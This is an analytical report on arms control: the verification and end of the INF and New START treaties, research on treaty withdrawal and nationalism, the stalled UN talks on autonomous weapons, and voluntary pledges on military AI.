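Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the bases to check the list, then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. Each side kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty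 specified, but the ban had no end date.

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) covers the dispute that followed. In July 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let countries test missiles designed for launch from ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

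Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of a breach, because American missile-defence launchers in Romania were similar to ship launchers that fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés, but the United States and its main allies stayed away, and nobody can tell a missile's range from its canister. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the next month and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

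American intelligence therefore seems to have detected the breach without inspectors. Russia still did not return to compliance, and after five years of complaints the only penalty the United States had left was to stop complying too. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles before the Americans did, but it dropped that restriction in August 2025 (Burrows, 2025, *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*).

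### New START and the end of nuclear limits

New START covered the long-range weapons that the United States and Russia aim at each other's territory. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Because the treaty limited these weapons rather than banning them, inspectors had to count them.

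Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their weapons and where they kept them. They also notified each other whenever they moved a missile, retired one or brought a new one into service, and by early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 of these messages. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* also reports that each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to 10 of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the objects inside. The hosts could keep these objects covered to protect the design.

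A few such visits can deter much cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and hides extra warheads on 40 of them. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one of the 40. Ten visits in a year give about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and three years of visits give about 96 per cent. A country that hid warheads on only four missiles would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection for a year, but would gain very little.

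The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data but said it would keep to the limits. The United States then withheld most of its own data. For the next three years each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite but could not check how many warheads each missile carried.

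American officials had earlier judged that Russia was not exceeding the limits on a large scale, but they became less sure of its compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the US compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. Even so, Russia seems to have stayed close to the limits it had promised to keep for three years after inspections ended, while fighting a major war and building new weapons. It probably did so because the Americans could have added warheads too, and because several hundred more would have been of little use to a country that already had about 1,550.

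The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump first said this "sounds like a good idea to me". On the day the treaty expired, he called it a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", and proposed that experts work on a new one. The War Zone (2026) reported that his press secretary knew of no temporary agreement to keep the limits. Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections, but the compliance report's findings on warhead numbers fell well short of a gross violation.

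The treaty therefore ended with nothing binding in its place. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking and to work on a successor, but it thinks both are poised to deploy more weapons. The American objection was partly about China. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with one nuclear power no longer made sense when the country faced several, according to RFE/RL (2026). But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles if Washington ignored Putin's offer. Each country still has to fear how the other would respond to a buildup, but it now has much less information about whether the other is building up.

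### Do nationalist governments leave more often?

The largest body of evidence on why countries leave concerns international organisations, from the League of Nations to fisheries commissions. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no systematic link with nationalism. Countries are more likely to leave when their aims have diverged from those of the other members, or when they are losing power and expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Many exits are attempts to force a change in the rules, and about half the countries that leave come back.

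The two political scientists had tested nationalism more closely in 2019, using data on 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They tried seven measures of nationalism, based mostly on the platforms of governing and opposition parties. On every measure, nationalist states left slightly more often, but never by enough to rule out chance. Governments publicly gave a nationalist reason for fewer than 3 per cent of withdrawals, but this is weak evidence because a nationalist government can nearly always find a more respectable reason.

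Seung-Whan Choi, another political scientist, disagrees. He argues that party platforms miss how nationalist a leader is, so he used experts' ratings of how much governments appeal to nationalism to justify their rule, and found that nationalism does make withdrawal more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas replied that the experts give their ratings after the event, so they may call a government nationalist partly because it withdrew. Both criticisms seem right. But even in Choi's results, the effect of nationalism is no clearer than that of disagreement with other members, and smaller than that of other states leaving.

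None of this work covers arms treaties directly. The data include only bodies with a secretariat and at least three members, which rules out INF and New START, and the 2019 analysis left out treaties with no organisation attached. Threat should matter more in arms control than in these data, because a country that leaves a tourism body does not expose anyone to attack. Nationalism may also work differently in arms control.

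Counting exits can also make nationalist governments look more reliable than they are. *Beyond Exit* (2024), an article in *International Affairs*, examines populist governments, which overlap heavily with nationalist ones. Only a few of them have withdrawn from institutions, and the article describes other ways they disengage while remaining members. Many promises about AI are so loose that a government could likewise ignore them without formally withdrawing.

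Nationalism seems to make leaving easier to justify to the public. In four survey experiments with Americans, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, found more support for leaving such organizations when the question presented it as serving the national interest. The penalty abroad looks small enough that a leader who expects support at home might well accept it. Averell Schmidt, who studied treaties registered with the United Nations, estimates that in the seven years after a country leaves one, its fellow members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it.

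### Experiments on distrust in China and the United States

Nationalism could also work indirectly, through distrust of a rival. Several survey experiments have examined how ordinary people in China and the United States judge the other country's military intentions.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching experiments in the two countries to test whether people see their own side's military moves as defensive without realising how those moves look from the other side. They found evidence of this in both publics, and more in the Chinese one. They also tested the usual remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This produced a statistically significant change in which policies people supported, but often towards escalation.

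That result is understandable, because a person who already thinks a rival is hostile may well imagine hostile plans when trying to take its perspective. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the US Army, accepts that officers need to take China's perspective but warns that doing so can amplify a conflict. She finds that American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary.

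Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies by surveying both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about one of four things that scholars expect to calm a rivalry: weapons that observers can recognise as defensive, trade between the two countries, nuclear deterrence, and the other side's own fear. None of the prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. But a few lines in a survey are a weak treatment, so the result does not show that visible changes in weapons or deployments would also fail.

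*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, examines nationalism more directly. It reuses data from experiments in the two countries and finds that more nationalistic people consistently favoured tougher policies, especially if they also thought the other side was hostile. Unlike Kertzer and his co-authors, it finds that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, so the direction of that effect is still in doubt. The link with nationalism is only a correlation, and fear of an attack may make people more nationalistic.

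The officials who negotiate treaties may not think very differently from the public. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. Leaving decisions to a committee may not help either. In other experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several hawkish biases. Groups also revised their first estimate of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did when new information arrived, which would make it harder for a government to win trust through gestures that require sacrifice.

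### Threat or nationalism?

Finland's exit from the landmine treaty offers a rough way to separate the effect of nationalism from that of military threat, because Finnish nationalists had wanted to leave long before it happened. Jussi Niinistö of the nationalist Finns Party, who later became defence minister, wrote in 2014 that joining the treaty had been "a strategic mistake". One Finnish party proposed leaving that year, but Finland stayed. In 2025, nearly nine in ten of the Finnish lawmakers who voted chose to leave. Support for leaving had grown far more than Finnish nationalism had, and Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime.

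Geography also fits the threat explanation. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. Hungary and Italy, which are further away and both had nationalist prime ministers in 2025, stayed in the treaty. Norway also stayed, despite its Arctic border with Russia, so a threat does not force a government to leave.

Latvia's parliament offers a closer comparison. The 14 votes against leaving the mine ban came from two populist parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Latvia First had wanted to keep this treaty limiting the army, but six months later it led a campaign on cultural grounds to leave the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women that is unrelated to the Russian military threat. Parliament voted for that exit as well, though the president sent the law back.

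The president's outlook probably mattered more in the American decisions. The Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty but stayed in it, while the Trump administration left. The threat had also grown by then, because Russia had begun deploying the missile at issue and China, which the treaty did not bind, had many more missiles of the same class. New START allows a better comparison, because the Russian and Chinese arsenals can hardly have changed between the two administrations' decisions. In 2020 Trump's negotiators refused to extend the treaty without new conditions, and Joe Biden agreed to a full five-year extension within two weeks of taking office.

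## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike the landmine ban and New START, which governments agreed to and later left, a treaty limiting autonomous weapons has never existed. After more than twelve years of talks, governments have not even agreed to negotiate one.

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people.

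CCW members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held their first meeting in May 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. Events in Focus (2026) notes that the group has met every year since but has not begun negotiating a binding treaty, although most states want to. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that the United States rejected a treaty before a major conference that year and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

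In 2023 the members found wording that both camps could accept. They told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of good practices. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, a Dutch diplomat called the wording carefully crafted. The experts discussed the elements in 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted them on 4 September 2026.

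### What the September text would require

The text covers lethal weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks, it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the particular target and the time. The definition therefore excludes a missile that steers itself towards one chosen tank but includes a drone sent to look for any tank in a valley. It also seems to exclude software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however little time the officer spends on each one.

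States would have to use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They would set suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation, and ensure that someone could stop the weapon where feasible. They would also guard against biased data and *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. People would remain responsible for attacks. None of this is binding yet, because the text is only material for a later agreement.

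Many governments want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, has proposed the best-known version. Its proposal would ban weapons whose behaviour the user can't predict and weapons that target people. An army could still send an autonomous drone to hunt for tanks, within limits on time and place, but not for soldiers on foot.

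Delegates disagreed about whether the September text had kept the two tiers. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France and Spain said that it had and Cuba said that it had not, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The ICRC's assessment helps explain the disagreement, since it found that the experts had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to ban or restrict beyond them. So the first tier is still there, but it adds little to what armies already have to obey.

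Earlier drafts were stronger. Brazil's delegate said that every previous version had mentioned the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for investigators to be able to trace how they were used. The new text left all of this out. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) says that Russia and the United States weakened the text. He supports a treaty, but Brazil's and Austria's complaints are consistent with his account.

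### What counts as human control

Campaigners and many governments want the law to require *meaningful human control* over every use of force. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on a January 2026 consultation records a rival phrase, "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The experts settled on "control and human judgement". A person can exercise these directly or, as Italy's delegate pointed out, indirectly.

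Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to search ten square kilometres for an hour and destroy any artillery they find. She has studied the area, knows how the drones behave and can recall them. She is in control under the looser standard, because she made her judgement before the launch. A stricter standard would not be met, because refugees might arrive after forty minutes beside a gun she has never seen, and no person would judge whether that particular attack was justified.

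Opponents of the strict standard reasonably object that "meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate". A rule that a person must approve every shot would also forbid defensive weapons that few governments want to ban, such as a ship's gun that may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

A treaty could avoid some of this by setting numbers, such as a maximum number of hours or a maximum area for each type of target. The September text names the right kinds of limit but lets each government decide what is suitable. Russia wants that freedom. Its delegate called human control important but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods". Two armies with very different practices could then both claim to comply, and nobody could easily prove either wrong. The lost wording on traceability matters because records of how a drone chose its target are among the few things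 an outsider could check.

### How one state can block

The CCW works by consensus. Its members adopt a proposal only if none of them objects when the chair asks, so any one of the 128 can block a decision that all the others support.

Russia used this power to block the agenda on 16 November 2026, the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A second transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) shows that the dispute had already arisen at the September meeting, where Russia accepted the rules of procedure only if campaign groups kept to their specialist subjects and did not accuse any member state of anything. The November conference never adopted an agenda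 or rules of procedure, but it still took decisions.

Governments arrived with very different plans for the next stage. The seven states in the table were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
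| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Most of the bargaining took place in private, so the best account of it, Løvold's, relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all of its operative parts. On Friday night supporters gave way in stages, accepting first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one with binding and non-binding elements.

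At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument no longer had to be a treaty, but Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

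The decision of 21 November therefore does not mandate negotiations on a binding treaty. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, again by consensus. Their first session opens on 1 March 2027. In their report to the members' 2028 meeting, they will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is some progress, since the experts' last task was only to collect elements for an instrument and they now have to write it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign against these weapons, called the result the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a "clear and immediate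 negotiation mandate".

Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for five years and an instrument that was non-binding from the start. It got two years, and whether the instrument will be binding was left open. But either country can object again in 2028.

### What the military powers argued

The United States praised the September text and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. In a paper of 4 November, it argued for a non-binding instrument, which governments could adopt without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them well. American policy has been steady. Officials in the first Trump administration stressed the humanitarian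 benefits in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), and a State Department spokesman under President Biden told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding treaty. Washington promoted voluntary declarations instead.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing arguments for any new restrictions or prohibitions. Like the Americans, he said the weapons had big advantages for complying with humanitarian law. He also wanted the CCW to remain the only forum and said taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

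China said much less, welcoming the text and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but an army would lose little by giving these up, because China described them as weapons that, among other things, killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once launched.

India wanted the experts to keep deliberating, with "sufficient time", and to exchange information on how governments carry out the agreed principles. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said countries "inhabit different security realities". India has nuclear-armed neighbours on two sides, so it would risk more than Austria or New Zealand by restraining itself if others didn't.

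Israel's delegates said at earlier rounds of the talks that autonomous weapons could have military and humanitarian advantages, and they opposed a new treaty. Israel has since voted against the UN General Assembly's recent resolutions on the subject.

Russia's refusal is a little puzzling, because it could sign a hard-to-check treaty and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Perhaps it expects that its use of autonomous weapons in war would be too visible to deny. It may also doubt that the Americans would keep their word. A government that refuses to make a promise at least gives other countries accurate information about what to expect.

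### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. These duties apply to any weapon, as the United States argued in a 2024 submission to the UN. A commander who releases a drone that cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier therefore already breaks the law. A new treaty would either repeat that rule or forbid weapons that can be used lawfully, including some that might hit the wrong person less often than a frightened soldier does. On this view, the remaining work is practical, and military lawyers and engineers can do it better without a treaty.

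The same submission complained that governments did not agree about which weapons they were discussing. That argument was strong in 2024 but is now weak. The American delegate told the September meeting that a shared description had "long eluded" the experts and that reaching one was a major advance. France and the United States both pointed to one of the remaining gaps, the question of when an army must repeat the legal review of a weapon it has modified. For example, a software update may change how a drone behaves after it has passed review.

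Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law assumes that a person weighs the circumstances of an attack. To judge whether harm was excessive, lawyers consider what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. When a machine picks the target an hour after launch, the commander may not know what the target is or who is standing near it. Existing law does not specify how old or vague her information may be. Austria fears that each country will settle such questions for itself and their interpretations will diverge.

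Enforcement is also weak. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states already have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them. But governments carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them. Relying on existing law therefore largely means trusting the good faith of defence ministries, which the other side doubts.

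The change to the wording on predictability counts against the claim that existing law is enough. Brazil's delegate said that the September text no longer recognised an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If that ban is already law, a government that intends to obey it gives up nothing by repeating it. Some governments may have feared that a vague word like "predictable" would later be used to ban useful weapons. That is a legitimate worry about drafting, but governments that had it did not think the law's application was settled.

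Delay probably helps opponents of a treaty more than its supporters. Once a weapon is in service, factories depend on orders for it, soldiers train with it, and diplomats have to write rules that allow it. Supporters cite the laser protocol because it came before armies had anything to give up. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The United States argues that voluntary rules are quicker, but its argument is less persuasive because it proposed taking until the end of 2029 to write the first version, two years later than the seven states wanted a draft treaty.

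### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions, but the resolutions aren't binding. Its First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, has discussed autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, to back a resolution calling for further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it, and the United States voted in favour. The 2025 resolution urged CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. It passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States and Israel voted against it. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The opponents were again Russia,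 Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States, and China abstained.

The American switch looks like the New START case, in which a new president changed the policy while the threat stayed much the same, but American policy changed less than the vote suggests. The Biden administration had also refused to negotiate a treaty, and it could vote for a resolution that called only for consultations without giving up much. The later resolutions pointed more directly towards negotiations. The biggest change was in Washington's willingness to side openly with Russia and North Korea against the majority.

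Support for binding rules has grown in Geneva too. In September 2025, 42 states told the experts they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 such states. Midway through the November conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. The three counts did not all measure the same thing, and being open to talks is a weaker commitment than wanting a treaty.

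### A treaty without the military powers

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Løvold now thinks that governments that agree will have to act outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated the landmine ban outside it in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote.

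Not every supporter of a treaty wants to move the talks to another forum. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that splitting the talks between forums could deepen the divisions. Singapore's delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build and use these weapons stayed out, and that a premature one would not be the "gold standard" its supporters hoped for. The consensus rule gives those states a veto, but it also keeps them in the talks, and they are more likely to observe rules they helped to write.

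A separate treaty could still influence countries outside it. Members could refuse to export parts, companies based in member countries would have to stop making the banned weapons, and allies would have to plan joint operations around the ban. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet President Obama restricted American use of mines in 2014 and came close to the treaty's terms everywhere except Korea. President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden brought them back in 2022. A treaty can evidently change the policy of a country that hasn't joined it, but the next president can reverse the change without violating the treaty.

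A separate treaty banning unpredictable weapons would probably last even if Russia stayed out, because armies have little use for such weapons anyway. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change more, but countries such as Finland and Poland would also have to give up more to join it. Both have just left the landmine ban because of Russia, and they would probably either refuse to sign or leave when they next felt threatened.

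## Voluntary pledges on military AI

While the CCW talks went on, many governments endorsed non-binding pledges on military AI. These pledges cover weapons and other military uses of AI, such as proposing targets, managing supplies and choosing whom to promote. No court or inspector enforces them, and a government can abandon one without giving the notice that the landmine treaty requires for withdrawal.

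### Three summits

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where officials meet companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit has ended with a text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
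| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The first figure comes from GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), though the Dutch foreign minister claimed more than 60 on the day (Hoekstra, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended in Seoul. Russia endorsed none of the three texts. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that the hosts did not invite Russia to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine.

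REAIM's Call to Action (2023), issued in The Hague, asked little of the governments that endorsed it. They said they would work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with AI, and they invited states to write national strategies. They also acknowledged that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, or do harm by accident if it adopts AI without enough testing, so governments could cite the text to support either fast or cautious adoption.

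The Seoul text, REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), was more specific. In it, governments called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that their efforts should not hamper military research. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives the nuclear wording as China's main reason for refusing to endorse the Blueprint.

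The A Coruña text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), deals mostly with practice. Under it, armies should review new AI weapons for legality, train operators before they use a system, and keep records that let investigators trace what went wrong. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. Other items are softer. For example, governments are only urged to "consider" risk assessments. The text drops the nuclear clause, but this did not bring China back. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

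When the A Coruña summit closed, only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the text, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The number had risen to 40 three weeks later, by RSIS's count, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 names, still well short of Seoul's total. A UN researcher who advised on the process told Waldersee that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates instead said tension between Washington and Europe had made countries hesitate to sign any joint agreement. Both happened at once, so it is hard to say how much the content of the text deterred governments.

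### The American declaration

The United States launched its own pledge at the Hague summit and updated it in November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) sets out the pledge's ten measures with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped write the measures.

Under the declaration, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure they use military AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee systems whose failure would have grave consequences. Each system should have a well-defined purpose, and armies should test the system against it throughout its life. Operators should learn the system's limits, partly to guard against automation bias. The declaration also calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

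Endorsing governments promised to carry out these measures and to publish "appropriate information" about how they did so, though each government decides what is appropriate. Under one measure, the data and methods behind a system should be transparent and auditable, but only to the country's own defence staff. Steene and Jenks say the measure was never meant to let outsiders examine the data and methods.

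By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among them and that China was not. The U.S. State Department's announcement (2023) did not list Russia among the endorsers.

That month, 46 of the endorsing governments and 14 observers met near Washington. They set up working groups on testing and safeguards, on training and documentation, and on legal review and oversight. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) quotes Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, who wanted the declaration to be "not just a piece of paper". The group planned to meet again in 2025, but Just Security reports that the process stopped when the American administration changed that year.

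The United States also changed how it voted at the UN. In 2024 it backed a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, separate from the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution in the First Committee, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5.

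The United States' *Explanation of vote* called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty", but welcomed talks with other countries elsewhere. That objection does not explain why the declaration lapsed, because the declaration was a voluntary effort led by Washington outside the UN. The United States still used the declaration's vocabulary in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), where its delegation claimed to set the "gold standard for responsible military use of AI".

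### How a pledge without force could work

Diplomats often call such promises *confidence-building measures*, steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a legally non-binding agreement in which the Cold War blocs agreed to announce large military manoeuvres at least 21 days ahead. An army that knew about an exercise in advance was less likely to mistake it for an invasion.

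The A Coruña text lists steps governments could take on military AI: describing their policies and review methods to each other, holding joint exercises, visiting each other's research centres, and arranging ways to talk in a crisis. Suppose a software fault makes a navy's unmanned boat swerve towards a foreign warship. The warship's captain is less likely to open fire if the two navies have a telephone line and he already knows that such boats sometimes misjudge distances. These steps help most when neither side wants to fight. They do much less against a government that lies, since a visitor to a research centre can't see what the software will do in a war.

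Pledges can also give armies a shared vocabulary. Under the American declaration, for example, states should minimise "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks explain that some bias is deliberate, as when an army sets its promotion software to favour air-defence officers. Officials who have not settled this distinction may misunderstand each other for days. But states can also end up agreeing on terms instead of limits. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many of the international conversations in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns.

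Concern for its reputation may also lead a government to keep a pledge, because a public promise gives allies, journalists and voters a standard to judge it by. This works only if they can see a breach, and hardly any of the measures in these pledges are visible from outside. For example, people abroad can't tell how long an army tested its targeting software.

The most ambitious hope is that voluntary norms will become firmer rules. Steene and Jenks called the declaration "only a first step" towards strong international norms, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) described it as a blueprint for a growing consensus. There is a precedent from 1986, when the countries of the Helsinki process agreed to announce smaller manoeuvres too and to let foreign inspectors check them. But both superpowers were still taking part then, whereas the REAIM summits had lost China's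 support by the second text and the United States' by the third.

Even if a pledge never hardens, other countries might learn something from it about the government that makes it. As with the limit on drones in the earlier example, this works only if a less restrained government would be less likely to sign. The Hague text fails this test because governments with very different plans for military AI could accept it and give up almost nothing. Signing at A Coruña was probably more informative, because so many governments declined. But most of the countries whose restraint matters most to others did not sign.

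### Did the pledges change anything?

One test of the pledges is whether national policies followed them. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. All six are putting AI into their armed forces, and the students concluded that the main motive was fear of falling behind other countries.

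The dates in their study do not suggest that the pledges led countries to adopt military AI policies. India's defence ministry drew up its plan for military AI in 2018, France published its own in 2019 and Britain in 2022, all before the first summit. France created a defence AI agency in 2024, after endorsing the Hague text, but the agency carried out the 2019 strategy and was meant to speed up adoption. India's generals say that armies should test AI rigorously and that commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions. India is not on the list of countries endorsing the A Coruña text, so a country can profess much of what is in these texts without endorsing them.

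The United States mostly pledged to do what it had already told its own forces to do. The Pentagon had ethical principles for AI and a directive on autonomous weapons before the pledge, and Steene and Jenks trace the pledge's measure on bias directly to those principles. The United States kept the pledge out of self-interest, for as long as the administration saw an interest in leading.

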